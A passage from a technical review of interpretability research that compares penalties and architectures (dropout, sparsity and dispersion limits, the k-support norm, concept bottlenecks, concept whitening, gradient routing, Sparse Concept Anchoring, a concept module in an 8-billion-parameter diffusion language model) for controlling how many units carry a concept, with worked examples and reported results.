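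The last two convolutional layers were an exception in both networks, with nearly the same highest selectivity whatever the strength of the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the penalty may have less effect so close to the output. The output layer has to separate the classes using weighted sums, so training encourages the layers just before it to keep class information in a form those sums can use. In these layers, the search gives no evidence against selectivity having moved off-axis.

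All three networks were image classifiers from before 2021, and Leavitt and Morcos caution that the results may depend on the benchmark datasets they used. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up in which lower selectivity made networks more robust to naturalistic image corruptions. This is a practical reason to reduce selectivity, but it does not show how easily people could interpret these networks.

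### Does dropout make networks harder to interpret?

A reader commenting on the Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge (the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows) conjectured that dropout and L2 regularisation make current models much less interpretable, because both encourage a model to spread each concept over several units. A reply on behalf of the report objected that changing the regularisation could badly harm performance, since polysemantic units may work better.

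Dropout discourages a network from storing a concept on one unit, because the concept then has no backup if that unit is dropped. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) gives this argument some theoretical support by treating each layer as a noisy channel. If dropout removes a fraction D of the units, a code without redundancy loses that fraction of its remaining information at every layer, leaving (1 − D)ᴺ after N layers. A redundant code can correct the errors and keep about 1 − D throughout. With 10% dropout and ten layers, the non-redundant code keeps about 35% of the information and the redundant code about 90%.

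Marshall and Kirchner found that in image autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input, random projections of the activations captured more of the input when the dropout rate was higher. Dropout could therefore make single units less informative while making a whole layer easier to read, but they leave open whether it does.

Dropout does not always make single units harder to interpret. Srivastava and colleagues trained two autoencoders on MNIST, each with 256 hidden units, one with dropout and one without. The individual units trained with dropout appeared to detect edges, strokes and spots, while those trained without it did not seem to detect anything meaningful. Test reconstruction error was similar. Dropout also lowered the mean activation from about 2.0 to 0.7, with few units highly active at once. These results contradict the conjecture that dropout makes single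 units harder to interpret in at least one small network, although the researchers judged the units by eye, and sparse activity does not show that each concept sits on few units. If dropout works mainly by copying features across units, a concept can gain units without any of them becoming harder to understand.

More recent evidence suggests that dropout has a different drawback, which is that it can reduce the number of features a network represents. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on an artificial task that combines three parity problems. They identified each network's features with a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. They then calculated the effective number of features by measuring each feature's fraction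 of the total activation and taking the exponential of the entropy of those fractions. Dropout lowered this number by up to 50%, with the largest reductions in narrow networks.

Bereska and colleagues propose that backing up each feature on several units leaves room for fewer features, as it would in the 16-unit layer. But accuracy fell along with the feature count, so the network may have failed to learn some of the missing features. The researchers describe the result as preliminary. If it holds more widely, dropout could make networks harder to interpret by increasing the number of units per concept, but also easier to interpret by reducing superposition.

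The evidence is weaker for language models. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), a paper on specialised language models, takes up Marshall and Kirchner's argument about redundancy but does not test whether dropout during training makes units harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that the presence of polysemantic units is not enough to show that superposition caused them. It is not enough to show that dropout caused them either. Separating these possible causes would require comparing transformers that differ only in dropout rate, whereas Srivastava, Marshall, Bereska and their colleagues compared autoencoders and small networks. They also varied dropout rather than weight decay, so they did not test the conjecture about L2.

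## Constraints with both a lower and an upper limit

A network can satisfy a sparsity constraint by putting a whole concept on one unit, and a dispersion constraint by spreading it thinly over the whole layer. Together, the two constraints rule out both extremes. In the simplest two-sided constraint, at most k units have a non-zero loading for the concept and no unit's share exceeds t.

A cap of t on each unit's share requires at least 1/t units, so it is compatible with a limit of k units only if t is at least 1/k. For example, four units capped at 20% each could account for only 80% of the concept. If t is exactly 1/k, all k shares must be equal, and only the choice of units and the sign of each loading can vary. With k = 8 and a cap of 25%, the concept can use four to eight units, and the shares can be unequal if it uses more than four.

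Both limits can also be imposed as penalties, one on shares above the cap and the other on the total share outside the k largest units. With k = 4, the second penalty is 0 for a one-unit concept and 0.75 for a concept spread evenly over sixteen units. The lopsided concept, with 90% on one unit and the rest split evenly among fifteen others, incurs both penalties because its largest share exceeds a 25% cap and its second penalty is 0.08.

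### The price in a fixed network

Suppose the 16 units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the network is fixed, so the limits apply only to the weights of a read-out. The concept's value on each input is the sum of each unit's activation times its loading. If the weight and loading vectors both have length 1, the read-out's correlation with the concept is their dot product.

A concept spread evenly over all sixteen units has a loading of 0.25 on each. If a read-out can use only four units, the best weights are 0.5 on any four, which give a correlation of 4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5. If the concept is on one unit and no unit can have more than 25% of the squared weight, that unit's weight is at most √0.25 = 0.5. The other 75% must go to units that carry nothing about the concept, so the best correlation is also 0.5.

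| Where the concept sits | At most 4 units | No share above 25% | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One unit with 90%, fifteen splitting the rest | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Four equal units | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sixteen equal units | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A read-out with a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the concept's variance. The upper limit excludes useful units when the concept is spread over sixteen units, while the cap forces in useless ones when the concept occupies a single unit, so loosening one limit does not correct the error caused by the other. Allowing eight units raises the correlation for the sixteen-unit concept to 0.71 but leaves the one-unit concept at 0.5. Raising the cap to 50% improves the correlation only for the one-unit concept.

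The cap does much less harm when other units resemble the one that carries the concept. If three other units correlate at 0.9 with that unit and with one another, an equally weighted sum of all four correlates at 0.96 with it. But these near-copies add little independent evidence.

Training the network under the constraint can reduce the loss of accuracy, because the network can move the concept to units where it satisfies the constraint instead of reading it less accurately. In a linear layer, a rotation can spread any one concept equally over four units without changing the function the network computes. In a layer of sixteen units, it can do this for sixteen perpendicular concepts at once. The layer splits into four blocks of four units, and the four concepts in each block have the loadings (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). These directions are perpendicular,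 so the concepts don't interfere, and each satisfies both limits.

Each unit now serves four concepts, and the concepts within a block differ only in their pattern of signs. If each unit could serve only one concept, the layer would represent twelve fewer concepts. A ReLU layer also sets negative values to zero, so using sign patterns there would require a baseline that keeps the units positive.

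### Hoyer's projection to a fixed sparseness

Requiring sparseness to equal an exact value sets both a lower and an upper limit on it. Hoyer introduced such a target in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004), for a method that describes each image as a sum of non-negative basis images. He called sparse coding a useful middle ground between fully distributed codes and codes with one unit per item.

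For n loadings of total length L2, a sparseness of S requires

L1 = L2 × (√n − (√n − 1)S)

Hoyer's projection finds the closest non-negative vector with the required L1 and L2:

1. Add the same amount to every entry so that they sum to L1.
2. Move in a straight line away from the point where all entries are equal, until the length is L2.
3. If any entries are negative, fix them at zero, correct the sum by changing the remaining entries equally, and return to step 2.

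The algorithm can handle negative loadings by working with their absolute values and restoring the signs at the end. In Hoyer's factorisation, each training update takes a small gradient step to reduce the reconstruction error, then projects back to the target sparseness.

A concept can meet the sparseness target without having the spread a designer might expect. Four equal units out of sixteen have a sparseness of 0.67, which for a vector of length 1 means an L1 of 2. Projecting the lopsided concept to that value raises its largest share from 90% to 93%, because the first step subtracts 0.011 from every loading and the second enlarges the differences between them. A concept on one unit ends up at the same point as the lopsided one. For a concept spread evenly over all sixteen units, every vector that meets the target is equally close, so the projection need not produce four equal units.

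*A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses the same measure but says it arguably captures skewness rather than sparsity. The projection is nevertheless also used outside factorisation, and *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) discusses it for training classifiers.

In Hoyer's experiments, the results depended on both what was constrained and the target sparseness. On one set of face images, setting the sparseness of the basis images to 0.8 gave local parts of faces. Lowering it to 0.2 gave whole faces, as did applying the 0.8 constraint instead to how often each basis image was used. On a less well-aligned set, where the unconstrained method found whole faces, raising the sparseness of the basis images from 0.5 to 0.75 produced parts. Hoyer judged these results by eye. The pixels in a basis image correspond to the units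 that carry a concept, whereas constraining how often the image is used limits how many inputs contain the concept.

### The k-support norm and group penalties

Argyriou, Foygel and Srebro (2012), in *Sparse Prediction with the k-Support Norm*, started from the set of vectors with at most k non-zero entries and a length of at most 1. This set is awkward to optimise over because averaging two of its vectors can produce one with too many non-zero entries. When k = 4, for example, the average may have eight. They therefore took the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, and defined a norm whose unit ball is this hull. The norm is L1 when k = 1 and L2 when k equals the total number of entries.

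*New Perspectives on k-Support and Cluster Norms* (2014) places the norm in a wider family that gives an intuitive formula. Each unit receives an allowance θᵢ, and the squared norm is

min Σ wᵢ²/θᵢ, with 0 < θᵢ ≤ 1 and Σθᵢ ≤ k

For k = 4, a concept spread over four or fewer units has a norm equal to its ordinary length, because each unit can have the full allowance of 1. If the concept is spread equally over sixteen units, each has an allowance of 0.25, and the norm is twice the ordinary length. In the lopsided case, the dominant unit has an allowance of 1 and the other fifteen have 0.2 each, so the squared norm is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4.

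Group penalties make the upper limit apply to sets chosen in advance. The group lasso adds up the lengths of the weight vectors in each group,

λ Σ_g √(Σᵢ∈g wᵢ²)

often with an extra factor for group size. It acts like L1 between groups and like L2 within them, so it tends to drop whole groups at a time. Block-sparse dictionaries rely on the same idea. Argyriou and colleagues show that the k-support norm is a group lasso whose overlapping groups include every possible set of up to k units.

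The table compares the penalties for concepts of length 1, using k = 4 and four groups of four units.

| Where the concept sits | L1 | k-support norm | Group lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One unit with 90%, fifteen splitting the rest | 2.17 | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| Four equal units in one group | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Four equal units, one in each group | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sixteen equal units | 4 | 2 | 2 |

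Both newer penalties remove L1's preference for putting a concept on one unit rather than four, which loosens the upper limit on spread. Neither adds a lower limit, because neither penalises a concept for using only one unit.

When units are identical, the k-support norm does favour some spreading. If their weights must sum to 1 and k = 4, the norm is 1 with all the weight on one unit and 0.5 with the weight split equally over four. It is still 0.5 over sixteen, so in this case spreading the weight beyond four units doesn't lower the norm further. Argyriou and colleagues warn that k need not match the number of non-zero weights in the fitted model, and recommend choosing it by cross-validation. They also prove that the norm exceeds the corresponding elastic-net norm by less than a factor of √2, so the practical gain over the elastic net may be modest.

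Their paper also mentions a set closer to the two-sided constraint, in which at most k entries are non-zero and none exceeds 1 in size. Its convex hull contains every vector with an L1 norm of at most k and no entry above 1 in size. The set limits each unit's loading rather than its share, so a single unit with a loading of 1 qualifies. With k = 4, the hull also contains sixteen units at 0.25, so a hard limit on the number of units needs a further step after the convex problem. Work on the convex part continues in *Relax-and-Sparsify Approximation Algorithms for Sparse Ridge Regression* (2026), which builds its algorithms on the squared k-support norm.

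### How many units a million concepts need

An upper limit on units per concept also limits how many concepts a layer can distinguish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, derive a bound for sparse autoencoders, where the "units" are the learned features. A concept counts as present when all the units in its set are active. If every concept has its own set of at most k units out of d, the number of concepts cannot exceed

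C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, k)

where C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from d. For a million concepts, this gives the following minimum widths.

| Units allowed per concept | Units needed |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Up to 2 | 1,414 |
| Up to 3 | 182 |
| Up to 4 | 71 |
| Exactly 4 | 72 |

Adding a lower limit of four units barely changes the number of possible sets, because most sets of up to four units have exactly four members. It also removes one source of confusion, since no concept's set can then contain another's. Without the lower limit, in a network with 182 units, a concept on three of them also activates the six smaller sets within its own, nearly all of which belong to absent concepts.

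Meeting the bound is necessary but far from sufficient, because the bound doesn't account for which concepts occur together. If two concepts use separate sets of four units, eight units are active when both are present. Those eight units contain 70 sets of four, so up to 68 absent concepts would also look present. The 16-unit layer has 1,820 sets of four, but at most 20 of them can be used if no two may share more than one unit.

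Different sets of units may also respond to the same inputs, and Zhang and colleagues point out that some concepts have a shape that no set of units can match. Each ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several units are all active is convex. Suppose inputs at 0 and 2 on a line are examples of a concept and an input at 1 is not. Any convex region that includes 0 and 2 also includes 1, however many units define it. A finite set of units can separate a concept exactly only if no non-examples lie inside the convex hull of its examples or come arbitrarily close to it. Even then, the theorems show that suitable weights exist but don't guarantee that training will find them.

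### A concentration penalty that killed its units

Two systems from 2026 pair opposing penalties in transformers, though neither pair acts directly on one concept's loadings. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained models with 125 million parameters in which many internal values lie between 0 and 1. The MLP block combines two such values, A and B, into A × B, read as "A and B", and A × (1 − B), read as "A and not B". The attention heads use the same construction for information they move between positions.

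A crispness penalty, v(1 − v), pushes each value v towards 0 or 1, so that a unit is clearly on or off. In the MLP blocks, it destroyed most of the detectors. Only 2% of the inputs to the MLP operations remained both crisp and responsive to the text, while most became constants. Applying the penalty to the MLP values raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 153 to 240 on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test.

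Oskin traces the collapse to an identity. If a value has mean μ, then

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

A perfect detector that is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, but so does a dead unit that is always 0. Becoming constant is the easier way for a unit to reduce the penalty, and once the unit is stuck near 0 or 1, it receives almost no gradient.

The repair adds a variance floor for each value, a penalty proportional to max(0, 1 − variance/0.003). A detector that fires on 1% of tokens has a variance of 0.0099, so it incurs no penalty.

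| Variance floor on | Crisp, responsive MLP values | Crisp, responsive attention values |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 20% |
| MLP only | 23% | 34% |
| Attention only | 8% | 49% |
| Both | 25% | 45% |

With both floors, perplexity on held-out text fell from 23.2 to 20.1 and LAMBADA perplexity fell to 144. Either floor alone recovered most of the lost performance, even though many values in the other part of the layer stayed dead, so good task performance can hide a partial collapse. A floor about three times as strong performed slightly worse. In a later version, each MLP unit learned its own blend of the logical operation and an ordinary activation function. This raised the figures to 78% for MLP values and 50% for attention, with similar performance. These percentages are sensitive to the variance threshold, and every result comes from a single training run.

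The crispness term concentrates each unit's values at two points, and the floor term keeps those values varying across inputs. Neither term limits how many units carry a concept, and that number varied greatly in the trained model. In the first layer, the "A and B" units computed only a handful of distinct operations, each copied across about 180 units. Late layers spread abstract concepts over many units, and no single unit was equivalent to any of these concepts, although one unit could detect a newline perfectly. Zeroing any single "A and B" unit had almost no effect, but zeroing all of them raised the loss by 0.65 nats.

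Oskin then added a decorrelation penalty, the average squared correlation between pairs of values. It reduced the mean correlation from 0.51 to 0.016 without lowering performance on LAMBADA, although the proportion of crisp, responsive MLP values fell from about 79% to 62%. Before the penalty was added, changing a concept required editing a median of 562 units that fired together. Afterward, editing one unit was enough and disturbed other predictions far less. No one has yet tested whether the penalty would harm performance on unfamiliar combinations of concepts.

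The paper gives conflicting accounts of how this affected spread. The experiment section describes concepts moving onto single units, but the discussion says decorrelation spread each concept more widely. The penalty allows either result. It discourages copies, because identical units have a correlation of 1. But if four uncorrelated concepts have equal variance, the units stay uncorrelated whether each concept has its own unit or all four are rotated evenly across four units. The edits are evidence for single units, but they don't measure how a named concept is divided among units. Oskin leaves to future work a penalty that concentrates a concept on fewer units.

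### Concentrated examples and varied labels

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, come closer to a two-sided limit. Their adapters convert the activations of selected transformer layers into a few dozen learned dimensions per layer, and the classifier sees only these. The dimensions have no concept labels during training. Several penalties shape them:

| Penalty | What it acts on | Direction |
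|---|---|---|
| L1 | Total activity on each example | Lowers it |
| Exclusivity | Entropy of activity across dimensions on each example | Concentrates it |
| Redundancy | Correlation between pairs of dimensions | Discourages copies |
| Usage, entropy floor | Entropy of a label's average activity | Spreads it |
| Usage, repulsion | Similarity between examples of one label, or between label averages | Makes usage more varied |

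A model can satisfy both exclusivity and the entropy floor, though they seem to conflict, without using several dimensions to support the same prediction. Suppose four sports articles each activate a single, different dimension. Each article has an entropy of zero, while the average for "sports" is spread equally over four dimensions. Removing one dimension would eliminate all the evidence for one article's label. The floor therefore only requires a label to use several dimensions *across examples*, which is weaker than requiring several dimensions to carry it on each example.

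The main ablations used GoEmotions, a dataset with 28 emotion labels, and adapters on all twelve layers of RoBERTa, which gave 672 dimensions in total. Macro-F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores. The results are means over five runs.

| Penalties | Macro-F1 | Activity in top ten dimensions | Mean correlation between dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 6.8% | 0.250 |
| Selected set, without usage terms | 0.453 | 13.0% | 0.208 |
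| Selected set without L1 | 0.455 | 7.6% | 0.228 |
| Selected set without exclusivity | 0.462 | 12.0% | 0.214 |
| Selected set without redundancy | 0.455 | 13.0% | 0.220 |
| Selected set plus usage terms | 0.442 | 16.2% | 0.202 |

L1 caused most of the concentration, and exclusivity added little. The usage terms, which include the entropy floor, made activity more concentrated rather than less, possibly because examples with the same label can most easily differ from one another if each uses only a few dimensions. The differences in macro-F1 are about as small as the variation between runs, so they don't show that any single penalty lowers it.

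Routing predictions through the adapters clearly reduced performance. In the main comparison, ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.523, compared with 0.459 for the adapter model with penalties and 0.451 for the same architecture without them. The drop was largest for rare emotions. Training the adapters on a frozen model that had already learned the task recovered most of the loss, bringing macro-F1 to 0.509.

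Performance fell more on some tasks than on others. On AG News, which has four broad topics, accuracy was 94.8% for RoBERTa and 94.4% for the adapter model. For toxicity detection, F1 on the main label fell from 0.716 to 0.708. The drop was larger for predicting a missing verb with Qwen2-7B, with the correct word among the top five guesses 75.7% of the time instead of 81.0%.

Ranjbar and colleagues also removed the ten dimensions that most supported each label. On GoEmotions, this lowered the label's probability by 0.28, while removing random dimensions lowered it by 0.001. The gap between these two drops was no larger than in the model without penalties. On AG News, the gap rose from 0.05 without penalties to 0.40 with them. The classifier clearly used the selected dimensions, but a dispersion constraint is supposed to prevent such high dependence on ten dimensions.

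Only the final AG News model used the entropy floor. The toxicity model kept only the repulsion between examples of the same label, and the GoEmotions and Qwen models used no usage terms. The AG News penalties were not ablated individually, so the effect of the floor is unknown. Even in that model, the exclusivity penalty sets no fixed maximum, and the minimum applies to a label's average. Neither these systems nor the earlier penalties set both an explicit minimum and an explicit maximum on the number of units that carry a named concept in a language model, so the drawbacks of such a constraint are known only for idealised cases like the 16-unit layer.

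## Assigning a concept to chosen dimensions

A limit on spread controls how many units carry a concept, but training still determines which ones. A designer can instead choose the dimensions in advance. Anyone who wants to monitor or delete the concept then knows where to look, as long as the concept stays in those dimensions and nothing else uses them. Four methods assign concepts in this way, and they require different amounts of labelling.

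| Method | Labels it needs | What it fixes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Every concept on every training example, in the original version | One output per concept, and a final prediction that uses only these outputs | An output can carry extra information |
| Concept whitening | A set of examples for each concept | One axis per concept, uncorrelated with the others | Uncorrelated axes can still share information |
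| Gradient routing | A mark on the examples that should train the chosen part | Which weights those examples update | Unmarked examples can teach the concept elsewhere |
| Sparse Concept Anchoring | A few examples of each chosen concept | A direction or set of dimensions that attracts those examples | Other concepts can use the same dimensions |

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, splits a network in two. The first part predicts a list of labelled concepts from the input, and the second predicts the task label from those concepts alone. For bird photographs, the first part might output probabilities for "red wings" and "hooked beak", which the second part uses to name the species. Each concept has a spread of 1 within the bottleneck, whatever its spread in earlier layers. When both parts train together, the loss, as Huang,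 Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, write it, is

task loss + λ × average loss over the concepts

A user who notices a wrong concept can correct it and get a new prediction. This is useful only if each output carries its own concept and nothing else. Leakage occurs when an output carries other information, or when its concept is also encoded elsewhere.

Joint training can reward leakage. Suppose two equally common species both have red wings, and they don't differ on any other concept in the list. If the first part outputs 0.99 for both, the concept loss is 0.01 and the task loss is ln 2, or 0.69, because the second part receives the same input for both species. If the first part outputs 0.99 for one species and 0.90 for the other, the average concept loss rises to 0.06, but a large weight on that small difference can separate the species and lower the task loss to about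 0.01. With λ = 1, the total loss falls from 0.70 to 0.07. Concept accuracy stays perfect because both outputs still round to "yes".

Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 would block this route, but the model would again have to guess between the two species. According to Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Koh and colleagues' remedy was to train the two parts separately and give the second part the true labels. The second part then never learns to use the small differences. Neither remedy prevents information about a concept from remaining in a correlated output. If birds with red wings usually have red tails, setting "red wings" to 0 leaves much of the same information in "red tail".

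### Whitened axes and routed gradients

Concept whitening, from Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), assigns concepts to axes inside an ordinary network instead of adding a bottleneck. It replaces batch normalisation with a step that gives every axis a variance of 1 and every pair of axes a correlation of 0. Rotating the coordinates preserves both properties, so the method can use a rotation that aligns each axis with examples of one concept. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, report in their review of earlier work that the method does not hurt performance.

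Zero correlation between two axes rules out only a linear relationship. If one axis takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another is its square, their correlation is zero, yet the second is 0 exactly when the first is. The examples also determine what an axis means, so an axis for "banana" may represent yellow if all the example bananas are yellow.

Gradient routing (Cloud and colleagues, 2024) masks the gradients from marked examples so that those examples change only a chosen part of the network. In the 16-unit layer, marked examples of a concept might update only the weights of units 1 to 4, but an unmarked example of the same concept can still train the other twelve units.

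### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski label only the concepts they want to place, and only on a few examples. Their network first rescales each activation vector z to length 1, so its squared entries add up to 1. Penalties then pull some vectors towards chosen places and push others away. The table shows the penalties for placing "red" on the first of four axes, and their values for two activation vectors, one leaning towards red and one the opposite way.

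| Penalty | Formula | Acts on | z = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | z = (−0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction to the red axis | 1 − z₁ | Examples labelled "red" | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Attraction to the first two dimensions | z₃² + z₄² | Examples labelled "vibrant" | 0 | 0 |
| Repulsion from the first dimension | z₁² | All examples | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Repulsion from the direction opposite red | max(0, −z₁) | All examples | 0 | 0.8 |

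A separation term, the average of (z·z′)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs in a training batch, stops the vectors from crowding together. Because of the high power, a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 adds 0.37 and a pair at 0.9 adds only 0.00003, so the term mainly affects vectors that are already very close. Because 100 is even, the term also pushes apart vectors that point in almost exactly opposite directions.

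Repulsion from the first dimension acts on red examples too, so it competes with the attraction. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore made repulsion strong at first, to clear the dimension, and let the attraction take over after about 200 of the 1,500 training steps. By step 750, repulsion from the dimension was close to zero. They found no fixed weights that worked in any of their experiments, and tuned the schedules by hand while watching the vectors move.

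### Deleting red without deleting cyan

Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 small autoencoders per experiment, each with a different random seed, to encode a colour's red, green and blue values in four or five dimensions and then reconstruct them. On average, 83 ± 8 of the 96,064 training samples, or about 0.09%, carried the label "red". The samples were drawn repeatedly from a grid of only 512 colours. Labelling was deliberately unreliable, so pure red received its label 8% of the time, or in about 15 of its roughly 188 appearances, and similar colours received it less often.

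They removed red in two ways. Suppression subtracts the red component from the activations while the network runs, leaving the weights unchanged. Deletion zeroes the weights into and out of the red dimension, and the network then rescales what remains to length 1. One design, called anchored, used only the two attractions. The other, called isolated, had five dimensions and combined attraction to the red axis with both repulsions. The table shows how much each method raised the mean squared reconstruction error, which was 0.00 for every colour before removal.

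| Colour | Anchored, suppression | Anchored, deletion | Isolated, suppression | Isolated, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | +0.28 | +0.33 | +0.21 | +0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | +0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For comparison, outputting mid-grey whenever the input is red gives an error of 0.25, and outputting a random colour gives 0.33 on average. Deletion therefore left the network essentially unable to reconstruct pure red.

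In the anchored design, deleting the first dimension also destroyed cyan. The attractions had arranged the vibrant colours in a wheel on the first two dimensions, with red at the positive end of the first axis and cyan at the negative end, so zeroing that dimension removed both. Suppression spared cyan because its formula acts only on vectors with a positive red component. Deletion still raised cyan's error by 0.25 in a network trained without the "vibrant" labels, so cyan's position did not depend on them. Attraction only places a concept in a dimension, and the repulsion terms reserve the dimension for that concept.

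Fraser and Wielopolski excluded every network that another one outperformed overall on selectivity, reconstruction and organisation. This left 4 anchored and 22 isolated networks, and the table describes the most selective of each kind. Selectivity here is R², the fraction of the variation in error across colours that similarity to red explains.

| Test | All 60 runs | Selected model |
|---|---|---|
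| Suppression, anchored design | 0.95 ± 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Deletion, isolated design | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.98 |

Suppression was reliable across seeds, but deletion varied a good deal, so the clean result for cyan, which comes from the best isolated network, may not hold for a typical one. The two rows also use different powers of similarity. Fraser and Wielopolski derived the square for suppression but used the cube for deletion because it matched the errors, a choice they explain only tentatively.

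The method can also place a concept that needs more than one dimension. In another experiment, the only anchoring term confined vibrant colours to the first two of four dimensions. Deleting those two dimensions raised the error by 0.33 for red, 0.31 for cyan, 0.19 for purple and 0.16 for lime, and left black, grey and white unchanged. The constraint fixes the concept's location and limits its spread to two dimensions, but sets no minimum share for either.

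Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge that this setting is far from a language model. Similarity between colours is unambiguous, whereas concepts in language depend on context and people disagree about how to label them. Anchoring more concepts would add more competing penalties, and nobody knows when these would begin to harm the main task. After deletion, red inputs might also produce unusually small activations before rescaling, which could reveal that something is missing.

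Transformers raise a further problem because, if the penalties act on the output of one block, a later block can still read the concept from the residual stream. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether anchoring can resist this. The problem doesn't arise with the colour decoder, because everything it receives passes through the four or five constrained dimensions.

### Measuring leakage

One test for leakage in a bottleneck replaces the predicted concepts with their true values and measures task accuracy. In the two-species example, setting "red wings" to 1 for both birds erases the difference between 0.99 and 0.90, so accuracy falls to chance even though every concept is now correct. A bottleneck that relies on leaked information should therefore gain less from true values, and may lose accuracy. Another test replaces the predicted concepts with false values. If this barely changes the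 task prediction, the network is getting its information some other way.

Huang and colleagues applied both tests to a bottleneck with an added constraint on the units behind the concepts. They split the feature maps of one convolutional layer into 16 groups whose activations correlate. The constraint rewards a high ratio of similarity within groups to similarity between them. It doesn't limit the number of units per concept or any unit's share. Similarity within a group is highest when all its units respond identically, so the constraint favours the kind of copying that Oskin's decorrelation penalty discouraged.

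They compared accuracy on photographs of birds (CUB), faces (CelebA) and animals (AwA2).

| Dataset | Concept accuracy, ordinary | Concept accuracy, constrained | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 90.8% | 90.6% | 65.3% | 68.7% |
| CelebA | 91.1% | 91.3% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| AwA2 | 93.3% | 93.5% | 75.4% | 75.9% |

The constraint did not visibly reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest that it discourages reliance on irrelevant cues, which could explain the gains in task accuracy. But each result comes from a single training run, so the differences may be noise.

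On CUB, adding the constraint increased how consistently the units in a group respond to one concept, with the score rising from 0.61 to 0.86. The fraction of a concept's relevant units that fell in one group rose only from 0.41 to 0.44. The combined score rose from 0.50 to 0.62, but it fell to 0.37 and 0.36 under two other training schedules, so the improvement depends on the training schedule as well as the penalty.

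The evidence on leakage is mixed. When given true concept values, the constrained model gained almost as much task accuracy as the ordinary bottleneck. When given false values, it lost more accuracy than a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. These results suggest that the constrained model leaks less than the embedding model, but not less than the ordinary bottleneck. Huang and colleagues caution against treating the intervention test as a direct measurement of leakage.

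Masking the background gave clearer results. On AwA2, the ordinary bottleneck lost 40% of its task accuracy and the constrained model lost 29%. The losses were 41% and 30% on CelebA, and 45% and 42% on CUB. The constrained model apparently relied less on the background, although this test would miss any information a concept leaks about the animal itself.

Results from training with fewer labels are harder to interpret. With 10% of the concept labels on CUB, the ordinary bottleneck had a task accuracy of 10.4% and a concept accuracy of 85.5%, while the constrained one had 63.5% and 88.3%. Huang and colleagues see this as efficient use of labels. But when most concept labels are missing, training places fewer limits on storing unnamed information in the concept outputs, so a leaky bottleneck could also keep its task accuracy. The concept embedding model kept a task accuracy of 59.4%.

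### Known and unknown concepts in a language model

No list of named concepts covers everything a language model must represent. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, therefore gave Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, a place for everything else. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked words and can work on several positions at once. Just before the final layer that predicts words, a concept module splits the hidden state h into three parts:

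h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Each known concept has a learned vector, which the module multiplies by a predicted activation between 0 and 1. There are more than 33,000 known concepts and three times as many unknown ones, which the model learns without labels. An automated system compiled the known concepts from tags on millions of documents, then trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text. The labels apply to whole passages, so training treats a concept as present if the model detects it at any masked word in the passage.

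The final layer is linear, so each possible word's score is an exact sum of contributions from the three parts. The sum would be exact even if the concept vectors meant nothing, because the residual is defined as h minus the other two parts. The link between the vectors and the concepts they are named after comes from training.

Madsen and colleagues took several measures to limit leakage. Early in training, they replaced the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones, so that the word-prediction loss could not make the activations encode extra information. They reduced this substitution to half of cases during pretraining and then to none, because labels are unavailable when the model is used. They also randomly dropped the residual during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

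An independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from repeating information in the known ones. For each batch, it sums the squared covariances between every entry of the known part and every entry of the unknown part. Like whitening, this removes only linear overlap. The loss also depends on scale, so halving the values in the unknown part cuts it to a quarter without making the two parts any more independent. Another penalty works against this shrinking by requiring the unknown part to reconstruct what the known concepts leave out.

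| Measure | After pretraining | After further training on selected data | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Fraction of word scores from concepts | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between concept names and the words they favour, from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The separation between known and unknown concepts was worst in the final model, although the other two measures improved. The middle row counts known and unknown concepts together, so 0.893 does not measure how much of a prediction depends on named concepts. A language model assigned the scores in the last row.

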